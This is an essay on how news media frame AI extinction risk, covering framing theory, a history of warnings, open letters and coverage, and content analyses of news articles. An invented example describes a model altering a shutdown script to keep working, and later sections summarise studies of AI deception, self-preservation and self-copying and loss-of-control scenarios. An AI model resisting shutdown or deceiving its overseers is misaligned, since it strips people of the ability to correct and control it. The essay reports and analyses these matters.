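# How the News Media Frame AI Extinction Risk, and the Contest to Set the Terms of Coverage

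## What is a news frame, and what is the claim that AI could end humanity?

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could kill every human being or put the future permanently beyond human control. Others in the field think the warning is mistaken, premature or self-serving. A journalist who reports the warning has to decide whether to present it as, for example, news of a danger or news of a company promoting itself. Communication scholars call the chosen presentation a frame.

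In a much-cited definition from *Framing* (1993), the American communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that to frame is to pick out some parts of a situation and make them stand out, so that the audience leans towards one reading of it. A full frame defines a problem, names a cause, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it treated events such as civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their "atheistic aggression" and commended American support for the other side. A single sentence can perform several of these functions, and a frame need not perform all four.

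What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred one certain to save 200 people to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the first programme was instead described as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent chose it.

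News stories rarely differ that cleanly. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) object that many studies compare messages with different content, such as one about financial risks and one about social consequences, and call the difference framing. They argue that such a loose definition makes framing include most of persuasion. The objection is fair, but rival accounts of AI risk differ in the facts they select as well as in their wording, so Entman's broader definition fits them better. Under that definition, though, it is hard to tell whether an account changed someone's mind through its facts or its presentation.

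Framing also differs from agenda-setting, the media's influence on which issues people think about. The founding study is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, then compared the answers with the emphasis in nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts. The two matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for the more prominent news items. McCombs and Shaw admitted that this did not prove the media caused the match. They also quoted the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who thought the press often failed to tell people what to think but was "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

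For AI, agenda-setting concerns whether people think about extinction risk at all, and framing concerns whether they see it as a danger, a sales pitch or something else. Scheufele and Tewksbury suggest that exposure to coverage may be enough to make people think about an issue, while framing is more likely to require that they pay attention to the coverage. Entman points out that finding a frame in a text doesn't show that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas to what they read.

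### One invented test, three openings

Suppose that an AI laboratory publishes the following result. Its engineers gave a new model a set of maths problems to finish and told it that a script would soon shut it down. In 7 of 100 runs the model altered the script and carried on working. The engineers suspect that the two instructions conflicted. They intend to release the model after more tests, and nobody outside the laboratory has repeated the experiment. One newspaper might lead with danger:

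> An AI model has disabled its own off switch in a laboratory test, new evidence that companies are building machines they may be unable to control. The model blocked its shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. The laboratory still plans to release it. This is a gamble with everyone's safety, and it calls for outside inspectors with the power to block a release.

Another might lead with publicity:

> An AI company got a day of attention yesterday by announcing that its unreleased model had resisted shutdown. The company wrote and ran the test itself, and counted 7 cases of resistance in 100. Frightening stories make software look powerful and cost less than advertising. Reporters should stop passing them on until someone outside the company has repeated the test.

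A third might lead with a fault:

> Engineers at an AI laboratory have caught a fault in a new model before its release, through testing meant to find such faults. The model, told to finish a set of maths problems, altered a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. The engineers suspect that conflicting instructions were the cause.

| Function | Danger | Publicity | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Machines that their makers may be unable to control | Promotion that passes for news | A defect in one product |
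| Cause | Companies that build such machines | A company's wish to make its software look powerful | Conflicting instructions |
| Moral judgement | The laboratory is gambling with everyone's safety | The company is using reporters, and they are letting it | The engineers did their job |
| Remedy | Inspectors who can refuse a release | No more coverage until an outsider repeats the test | None stated, which implies that present testing is enough |

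None of these openings misstates the laboratory's result. An editor could use the laboratory's report to correct a factual error, such as "70 of 100 runs", but not to choose among the three openings. Bias is a pattern across stories, so one story cannot establish it. If a newspaper used the danger opening for every laboratory result, whatever the result was, readers could fairly call its coverage biased. Every story has to leave most things out. Scheufele and Tewksbury note that most journalists use framing to fit a complicated subject into limited space or airtime, with no intent to deceive.

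Entman worried that reporters can follow all the rules of objectivity and still let the most skilful manipulators impose a frame, because a few opposing facts do not amount to a second interpretation with equal prominence. The danger story could quote the engineers' explanation in its ninth paragraph and still frame the event as a danger. Single words also matter, since "resisted" suggests a will in a way that "altered a script" does not. Following the sociologist William Gamson, Entman observes that once a loaded term becomes standard, anyone who uses a different one risks losing credibility or not making sense to the audience.

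### The claim and the grounds for doubt

An altered script would hardly be news without the larger argument about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term "extinction warning" is narrower and means a public statement that AI could kill all or nearly all humans. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses the same threshold of "all or almost all" and presents such events as possible and avoidable. In some of its scenarios, a state, an institution or a single person uses AI to kill on purpose, but most of the public argument is about AI that nobody intended to be lethal.

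The claim that AI could end humanity starts from the idea that AI may come to far exceed humans at nearly all mental tasks, a level that researchers call superintelligence. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that developers can specify a system's goals wrongly before training, late in training or after release. It recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a very capable AI whose only aim is to make paperclips converts the Earth into them. The AI does this without malice. Such a system would not have to be conscious either, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the belief that it would as a common misconception.

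The next step in the argument is loss of control. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources, keeps running and prevents interference, so a sufficiently capable system might seek all three whatever its final aim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document by AI scientists from several countries, defines loss of control as a state in which advanced AI operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it. People might also lose control passively, by handing over one decision after another. The last step is that loss of control leads to human extinction. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), those who make the argument expect a superintelligence to take over energy and materials that humans need to live, and think nobody could reverse the outcome. They insist on acting early because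 they expect no second attempt.

Doubters dispute several of these steps. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running American interview programme, from 2018 to March 2026. The most common replies from optimists included that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence, and that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed by people rather than shaped by evolution. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, also argued that AI will improve gradually, that the knowledge will spread quickly through the industry, and that countermeasures will keep pace as they have with earlier technologies. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of AI is impossible, answered that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but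 not from extinction.

Another doubt concerns the strength of the evidence. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 experimental studies of eight traits that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and an AI's ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses. The phrase is not an estimate of probability. The main weakness is that the experiments were artificial, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory. The invented shutdown test would have the same limit. The *Singapore Consensus* also treats such tests as evidence about component abilities, not as proof that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

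Artificial tests do not show that AI is safe, either. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions, so the evidence could stay weak even if the danger were real. Their review covers only systems available by mid-2025, and today's models are far more capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found extreme confidence hard to justify in either direction.

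The two sides mostly disagree about things reporters cannot look up. When Koçak and colleagues traced the podcast guests' disagreements about existential risk to their roots, about two thirds concerned forecasts or what causes what, 19 percent concerned current facts, and 11 percent concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. One podcast with a technical bent is a narrow sample, and language models did most of the sorting, but the result fits the argument as its proponents state it, since nearly every step is a prediction. Because reporters can check so little, coverage depends a good deal on which side carries the burden of proof and whose account becomes the primary definition, the first authoritative version that later speakers have to answer.

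### The groups in the dispute

AI companies sell the technology and also supply many of the warnings about it, but their safety policies cover different risks. In a table of these policies in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Elon Musk's xAI and the South Korean firm Naver list loss of control among the risks they cover. Amazon instead lists weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

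Safety campaigners want governments to restrict the most advanced AI or halt its development because they take the extinction argument seriously. Their opponents often call them "doomers". Critics focused on present harms also tend to want more regulation, but their concerns are misinformation, lost jobs or discrimination, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a diversion. Opponents of regulation include investors, executives and politicians who fear that new rules would slow the industry or help China. Some of them think the extinction risk is imaginary, while others think it is real but expect regulation to make matters worse.

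Governments regulate and promote AI, and they also sponsor some of the research that other groups quote. Countries at a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the series that includes the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, each nominated an adviser, but the experts who wrote the report kept full control of its content. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, stress that journalists are structurally independent of AI companies and can uncover harms that a company would prefer not to publicise. Journalists still depend on insiders for much of what they learn about unreleased systems.

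Some people belong to several of these groups. Risto Uuk, the evidence review's lead author, works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He also has posts at KU Leuven and the London School of Economics. One co-author is at the University of Cambridge and another is at RAND, an American policy research organisation. A reporter could accurately introduce Uuk as a campaigner or as an academic, and readers would probably weigh the words "weakly plausible" differently in each case.

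## How did AI extinction warnings become news?

The AI extinction warnings that made headlines in 2014 came from famous people, hardly any of whom built AI. That May the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote a newspaper article with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) opened with *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas, and argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The headline in The Independent named Hawking and the film but not Russell.

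Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave his best-known warning that October, when an audience member at an aerospace event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked him about AI. He guessed that it was humanity's "biggest existential threat", a phrase that Live Science (2014) put in its headline. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, quotes him at greater length. Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon in the belief that one can control it, and said that he was increasingly in favour of "some regulatory oversight". The headlines mentioned the threat but not his support for oversight. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* attributed the attention to Musk's standing as a technological pioneer and likened him to Iron Man.

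Hawking's most quoted remark was also an aside. In December the BBC asked him about new software that helped him communicate. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". For balance, the BBC quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". Each of these stories reported a celebrated person's fear rather than a new result in AI.

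The news agency AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) likened the scenario to the "Terminator" films, which newspapers had also used in 2012 to illustrate plans for the Cambridge centre. The familiar comparison saves reporters a good deal of explaining, but it also changes the claim, because the films show machines at war with humanity, while the AI in Bostrom's paperclip story isn't hostile to anyone. In the BBC's *Why Terminator* (2019), Yoshua Bengio complained that the films misrepresent how researchers build AI.

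Some researchers wanted less of this coverage. In January 2015 the new Future of Life Institute published a mild open letter about research priorities for safe and useful AI. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused CNET and the BBC of turning it into a doom story without interviewing anyone who had worked on it, and complained that reporters kept reusing quotations from Musk and Hawking, neither of whom was an AI researcher. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, said that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle". CNET and the BBC had misread the letter, but they were less wrong about the institute itself. After Musk pledged $10 million for research grants that the institute would administer, Popular Science added a note admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest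 in superintelligence.

### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's next famous letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 earlier that March. The letter called on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories did not quickly agree to a public and verifiable one. It also proposed new regulators, legal liability for harm, watermarks for synthetic media and public money for safety research.

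The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Its case for a pause rests on four questions about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. It would put the burden of proof on developers, requiring them to build powerful systems only once they were confident of good effects, and to follow safety rules that would make those systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

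The 2023 letter calling for an AI pause made an easy news story because it had a specific demand, a time limit and a billionaire signatory, Elon Musk. Axios and The New York Times both put him in their headlines, *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023) and *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I*. The headline of Kahn's (2023) Fortune report, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, included the phrase "6-month ban", although the letter explicitly ruled out a general pause on AI development. Reuters' first report, which the American broadcaster KSL republished as *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*, placed Bengio and Russell, who knew far more about AI than Musk, well down in the text.

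Musk's prominence helped the letter get attention, then gave its opponents something to attack. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* pointed out that he had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, and that his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Pranksters had also signed for other people, including Yann LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, before the institute started to verify names. Tegmark, by now the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that it was "quite hilarious" to suppose he was trying to slow a competitor. That may well have been true, but Tegmark was using the interview to discuss Musk's motives.

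Other opponents disputed the letter's content. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that the letter cited work by several of them. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, of the University of Connecticut, had co-written one of the cited papers, which argued that AI already in use could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. She said AI did not have to reach human-level intelligence to do so. Tegmark replied that citing a paper for one sentence did not mean claiming its authors' support for the whole letter.

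"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of large language models, was also cited in the letter. Its authors replied jointly through DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by one of them, Timnit Gebru. They agreed with some of the proposals, including watermarks. Their main objection was the distraction claim, that talk of extinction draws attention from harms AI is causing now. They listed exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the concentration of power, and wrote that the letter addressed none of them. That was a little unfair, since the letter does raise the question of whether machines should flood the public with "propaganda and untruth". But it presents this as a choice still to be made, while its critics were describing something already under way.

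These critics also wrote that they were "dismayed" by the letter's "positive media coverage". One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that the letter worked by "treating a lot of questionable ideas as a given". She objected that it had become the primary definition of the issue, so that even a scientist who thought "powerful digital minds" were imaginary had to begin by talking about them.

Those terms had reached the White House by 30 March, when Peter Doocy of Fox News asked at a briefing whether the administration would regulate AI, as the signatories wanted. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, gave a conventional answer about a policy blueprint from the previous October. Doocy then quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had written that without an indefinite halt "literally everyone on Earth will die". This time the room laughed, and Jean-Pierre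 thanked Doocy "for the drama". Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* explained that Yudkowsky thought the letter understated the danger.

### The statement of May 2023

Two months later another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, asked people to sign a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, deliberately left out reasons, dates and remedies. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) quotes him as saying that a long menu of proposed interventions "dilutes the message", and adds that the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

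The statement gave no reasons, so its weight depended on who signed it. The signatories included Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who had left Google that month. Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*, an Associated Press report, notes that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected the pause in March. The new statement committed its signatories to nothing in particular. Even so, The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* points out that the chief executives of Google and Microsoft had not signed it.

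The statement's organisers also wanted to make the fear respectable. Its introduction explained that people found it difficult to voice such concerns, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Hendrycks called the signing a "coming out" and told reporters that many insiders had been sharing their worries in private. The list of signatories is decent evidence that leading researchers were worried, though not that the worry was correct.

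The Center for AI Safety and reporters described the signatories differently. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with "Top AI Scientists", while Roose's New York Times report, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), began with industry leaders who feared the technology they were building. The first description gave the warning authority, while the second made it better news but also more suspicious, because it is strange for a manufacturer to warn against its own product. The press release's headline also went beyond the signed statement by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed that the dangers deserved similar priority, not that they were equally large.

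Suspicion followed within hours. The web address of the Los Angeles Times (2023) report contained the question "is it a marketing ploy", and Popular Science ran the headline *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. This is the marketing claim, that extinction warnings serve to advertise how powerful AI products are. Columbia Journalism Review summarised a fuller version, in which executives exaggerate the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who also co-wrote the DAIR reply, combined the marketing claim with the distraction claim. She wrote that when "AI bros" shout about a monster, people should pull off the mask, as in the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*.

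Critics of the March letter could ask what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4" or whether a footnote supported its sentence. The May statement left them almost nothing to refute except the signatories' motives. Those motives cannot all have been the same, because Altman had a company to promote and many of the academics did not. The claim that the warning was marketing was therefore strongest against the signatories whom reporters had named first.

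The sentence still had much of the effect Hendrycks wanted. Columbia Journalism Review reported the doubts, but reasoned that a dispute among experts over an existential threat was enough to make AI an existential question, and that journalists might have to get used to covering it as one. Its interviewer also asked John Mecklin, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, whether AI developers who raised an alarm were so different from the veterans of the atomic bomb project who had founded his magazine. Mecklin did not address the comparison, but he thought the warnings would be useful if they led governments to take the dangers seriously.

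### The magazine cover and the counter-coverage

In June 2023 TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted in the last word. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a hostile account of that year's coverage, opens by citing the cover as an example of mass hysteria and offers a commercial explanation. A Guardian writer said an article on worst cases for AI had attracted five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. The investor Ian Hogarth said his essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Both writers were describing their own articles, but their remarks suggest why editors would want more articles of this kind.

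The scientific journal Nature responded later that month with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which argued that talk of doom allowed company executives and technologists to dominate the debate about regulation. The editorial tried to shift the story to present harms, but it had to mention doomsday in its headline to dismiss it.

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed chiefly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The story treated extinction risk as a cause promoted by a well-funded network with influence in Washington, which shifted the focus from the risk itself to who was paying. Freethink wants reporters always to ask who is issuing a warning, who is funding it and what ideas shaped it. The answers can reveal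 an interest or a bias, but they cannot settle whether AI is dangerous. The same questions apply to people who say AI is safe.

### From signatories to employees

In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies published their own letter. They asked for more openness, an anonymous way to report safety concerns and a promise that companies would not retaliate against staff who spoke out. Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed it, but this time the story was about the insiders rather than the famous names. The New York Post (2024) reported that one of them, who had left OpenAI that April, put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or severely harm humanity at 70 percent, an alarming figure that nobody could check. The letter's requests were easier to accept, since a reader could favour protection for whistleblowers without believing that AI might cause extinction.

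That former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. It describes the near future of AI as a story with specific dates and two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone. This format suited the press because reporters could retell the plot, profile its author, and compare the story with events as the dates passed. In a May 2025 interview, Vice-President JD Vance said he had read it.

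In the same month, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and to stay under human control. Earlier critics had mostly accepted a warning's framing when they replied to it, or had attacked the people who gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor offered journalists a different starting point and a title short enough to quote. The New Yorker discussed the two works together under the headline *Two Paths for A.I.* This gave the sceptics equal standing, but it also made two documents represent a much wider range of views.

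In August 2025, The Atlantic published *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025). The headline used the opponents' mocking label, "doomers", but the line beneath it described the same people as "harder to dismiss". In September, Yudkowsky and a colleague, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states the book's argument, so reviewers had to repeat the claim whenever they named the book. The book became a New York Times bestseller with much the same claim that had drawn laughter in the White House press room.

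That autumn the Future of Life Institute went well beyond its call for a six-month pause, with a statement seeking a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition was new, as in 2023 the institute had relied on experts to certify safety. According to CyberScoop, the organisers pointed to polls that showed widespread public scepticism. By the institute's count, the statement has passed 134,000 signatures, against about 32,000 for the 2023 letter. Celebrity still helped it get coverage, and The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quoted Prince Harry along with Russell, who insisted that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense". Reporters had good reason to write "ban" this time, because the text does call for a prohibition.

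By then, coverage of the danger had itself become a news subject. Howard Kurtz's Fox News column *Apocalypse Now?* (2025) asked why the media were "suddenly freaking out", eleven years after Musk and Hawking had issued their warnings. It cited two recent essays, one in the New York Times and one in the Washington Post. The Times essay described Bengio losing sleep over the fear that an AI might engineer a lethal pathogen. It also quoted an optimist from Meta, but Kurtz bet that readers would remember Bengio.

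In February 2026 the loudest warning came from someone with no comparable reputation. Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, posted an essay called *Something Big Is Happening* on the social network X, where tens of millions of people saw it before most newspapers covered it. Shumer wrote mainly about work. He said new models had taken over the technical part of his own job and told readers to expect the same. In *AI out of control?*, Kurtz (2026) said the essay had completely changed his view, which he said almost never happened to him. The headline on his column called the essay an "apocalyptic warning", a term that reporters had mostly kept for extinction. The same web page had a video of the chief executive of Fox News Media complaining about too much "doomerism" in talk of AI.

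The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* reached American cinemas that March. Daniel Roher, one of its directors, was about to become a father, and he asked campaigners, sceptics and company leaders what kind of world his child would live in. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all appeared in the film. In 2014 Hawking and Russell had needed a Hollywood thriller to get extinction risk into a newspaper, but now there was a film about the dispute itself. Six months later, a resignation from Anthropic set off the next wave of coverage.

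## What do counts of news coverage show?

Content analysis is a better guide to how often the press writes about extinction than memorable celebrity warnings and magazine covers. Researchers collect articles by a fixed rule, sort them into categories by hand or with software, and report the share in each category. For AI, the results suggest that warnings became much more common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. But most coverage of AI's harms was about matters such as jobs, elections, privacy and bias rather than extinction.

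### Before and after ChatGPT

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. The articles run from the end of May 2022 to the end of May 2023, six months either side of ChatGPT's launch. The paper's counts rise from 132 articles a month to 842, a little over sixfold, though its abstract reports a tenfold rise in attention. The sixfold figure may also be slightly too high, because the team found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages.

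To study the language, they ran software over the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. It tagged words with "semantic frames", a linguistics term for the kind of situation a word calls up. The verb "warn", for example, calls up a speaker and a message. These frames are much narrower than the ones Entman described, and a sentence tagged as a warning could be about extinction or homework. Warning tags rose from about 8 in every 10,000 tags to 23. The share of articles with at least one tag related to danger, a group that also covered theft and weapons, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

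Two coders then read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before the launch (35 percent by one coder's count, 31 by the other's) and in about two thirds afterwards (64 and 67.5 percent). In the rest, AI was neutral or helped against the danger. Much of the change came from specific misuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one count and from 16 to 30.5 by the other, but an unspecified threat might be extinction or almost anything else.

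The study's closest measure of extinction talk is the number of articles that mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, though an article can discuss AGI without mentioning extinction, or the reverse. The number rose from 15 to 100, but the share of AI articles that mention AGI stayed at about 1.9 percent. Someone who read only AI news was therefore no more likely than before to come across AGI, while someone who read the news at random was several times more likely to. A critic who thinks such talk has flooded the press and one who thinks it is marginal could both cite correct figures from the paper.

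The sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement. It therefore includes the reaction to the pause letter but hardly any of the reaction to the statement.

### How much of the coverage is about extinction?

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) give a more direct estimate in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered English-language articles published by national news sites in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list and classify the harms each article reported. The model found at least one harm in 16,312 articles. An article could report several harms, so the shares for different harms overlap.

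| Category of harm | Share of articles reporting harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, deception in elections |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual images made without consent, hate speech |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control that leads to war |
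| Environmental | 1.9% | Use of energy and water |

Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, but the ranking is not very reliable. Allaham and colleagues started with twelve categories and dropped half because GPT-4o did not recognise them reliably enough. When tested on 1,060 harms that people had already classified, the model put about 15 percent in a plainly wrong category. Errors at that rate would not move societal harms out of first place, but they could easily change the order of two categories one percentage point apart.

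The choice of denominator affects the percentage more. The team collected the text of 42,853 articles about AI, and GPT-4o found no mention of harm in most of them. Articles that raised an existential risk made up about 2.8 percent of the whole collection. Either figure is low for a subject that has produced so many famous headlines. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news media have been more concerned with tangible present harms than with superintelligence.

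That conclusion is evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which stories about extinction crowd out stories about other harms. Societal harms appeared in seven times as many articles as extinction did. But these figures don't show whether extinction takes up more than its share of front pages or of politicians' time.

### One newspaper, four percentages

The effect of the counting rule is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a newspaper publishes ten articles about AI in a week, each 20 sentences long. One reviews a book about extinction and spends 17 sentences on the subject. Three others, about a chip deal, a school and a new law, mention extinction in one sentence each. The editor also puts extinction in two headlines, the one on the review and the one on the article about the law, to make the second less dull. Five of the ten articles report some harm from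 AI, including all four that mention extinction.

| What the researcher counts | Existential | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Headlines | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Articles | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Articles that report a harm | 4 | 5 | 80% |

All four percentages are correct. The share of sentences fairly measures how much space extinction gets, while the share of articles is closer to a reader's chance of coming across it. Headlines matter because many people read nothing else. The 7.2 percent in the 27-country study uses the same kind of base as the last row, so it is the higher of the two figures that the study's data support.

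Researchers differ in how much text they analyse around each mention of AI. Ryazanov and colleagues analysed only sentences that mention AI by name, so they would miss "It could kill us all" if the word "AI" appeared only in the sentence before. Others include a few sentences on either side, or the whole article.

The choice of categories can affect the results as much as the choice of units. In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues covered the same period but sorted harms with a list of risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations" rather than in a category of its own. Among the 12,385 articles that reported harm, the share in that category ranged from 14 percent in Australia to 21 percent in Israel, two or three times the existential share in the 27-country study. But these shares don't measure coverage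 of extinction, because the category also includes chatbots that make mistakes, systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI itself.

### Differences between countries and between left and right

National differences in the six-country study were mostly moderate. South African outlets wrote about economic and environmental harm the most, in 45 percent of their articles, compared with 25 percent in Israel. Australian and British outlets gave more space to deliberate misuse than American outlets did. In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9 percent of articles from Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 percent from North America, and it was rarest in Africa. Allaham and colleagues do not try to explain these gaps, and they think doing so would require local expertise.

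Coverage also varied somewhat with outlets' politics. Across the 27 countries, outlets that a media-rating website classes as right-wing raised existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles, compared with 6.8 percent for left-wing outlets. The figure for right-wing outlets in Oceania was 23.1 percent, but it is probably best ignored because the sample included very few such outlets. Three articles out of 13 would produce the same percentage.

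In the six-country study, American right-wing and left-wing outlets differed in what they covered as well as how much. In the category of system safety and failures, right-wing outlets concentrated on AI that might cause mass harm or "annihilate" humankind, while left-wing outlets wrote more about weaknesses such as safeguards that users can easily get round. However, five websites, led by Hot Air and NewsBusters, supplied over 90 percent of the right-wing articles, and the study put the much larger Fox Business in a separate right-of-centre group.

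Articles counted together in other categories differ even more. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36 percent of articles from right-wing American outlets and 25 percent from left-wing ones. Many of the right-wing articles were about AI that treated conservatives unfairly, or about Google's Gemini model portraying America's founding fathers as people of colour, so the higher percentage does not necessarily mean that the right worried more about racial bias. The left-wing articles included the case of Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error when she was eight months pregnant. A table of percentages puts both kinds of article in one row, although their writers would disagree about what the problem is, who caused it and what to do.

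### Is the coverage industry-led or cautious?

Critics were complaining before ChatGPT that companies led the conversation about AI and journalists went along with them. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet on British coverage from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, found that business voices dominated AI news and called for a wider range of speakers. Later critics added that this dominance led reporters to play down the risks.

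*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) seems to contradict them, but the articles it examined predate ChatGPT. It found that coverage in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal tended to be cautious between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded 208 articles on 40 points, such as whether benefits outweighed costs and whom the reporter quoted. The study therefore does not show whether coverage remained cautious after ChatGPT's release.

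The coverage was "cautious" in the sense that Vicsek and colleagues found few grand promises about AI. Reporters more often wrote that AI had fallen short of earlier hopes, and the most common criticism, in 53 percent of articles, was that it did not work well enough. The coverage still leaned slightly in AI's favour, with benefits outweighing costs in 46 percent of articles and costs outweighing benefits in 37 percent. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. About another 9 percent raised unforeseen risks or the idea of a "run-away train", and a different team might have counted some of these as existential.

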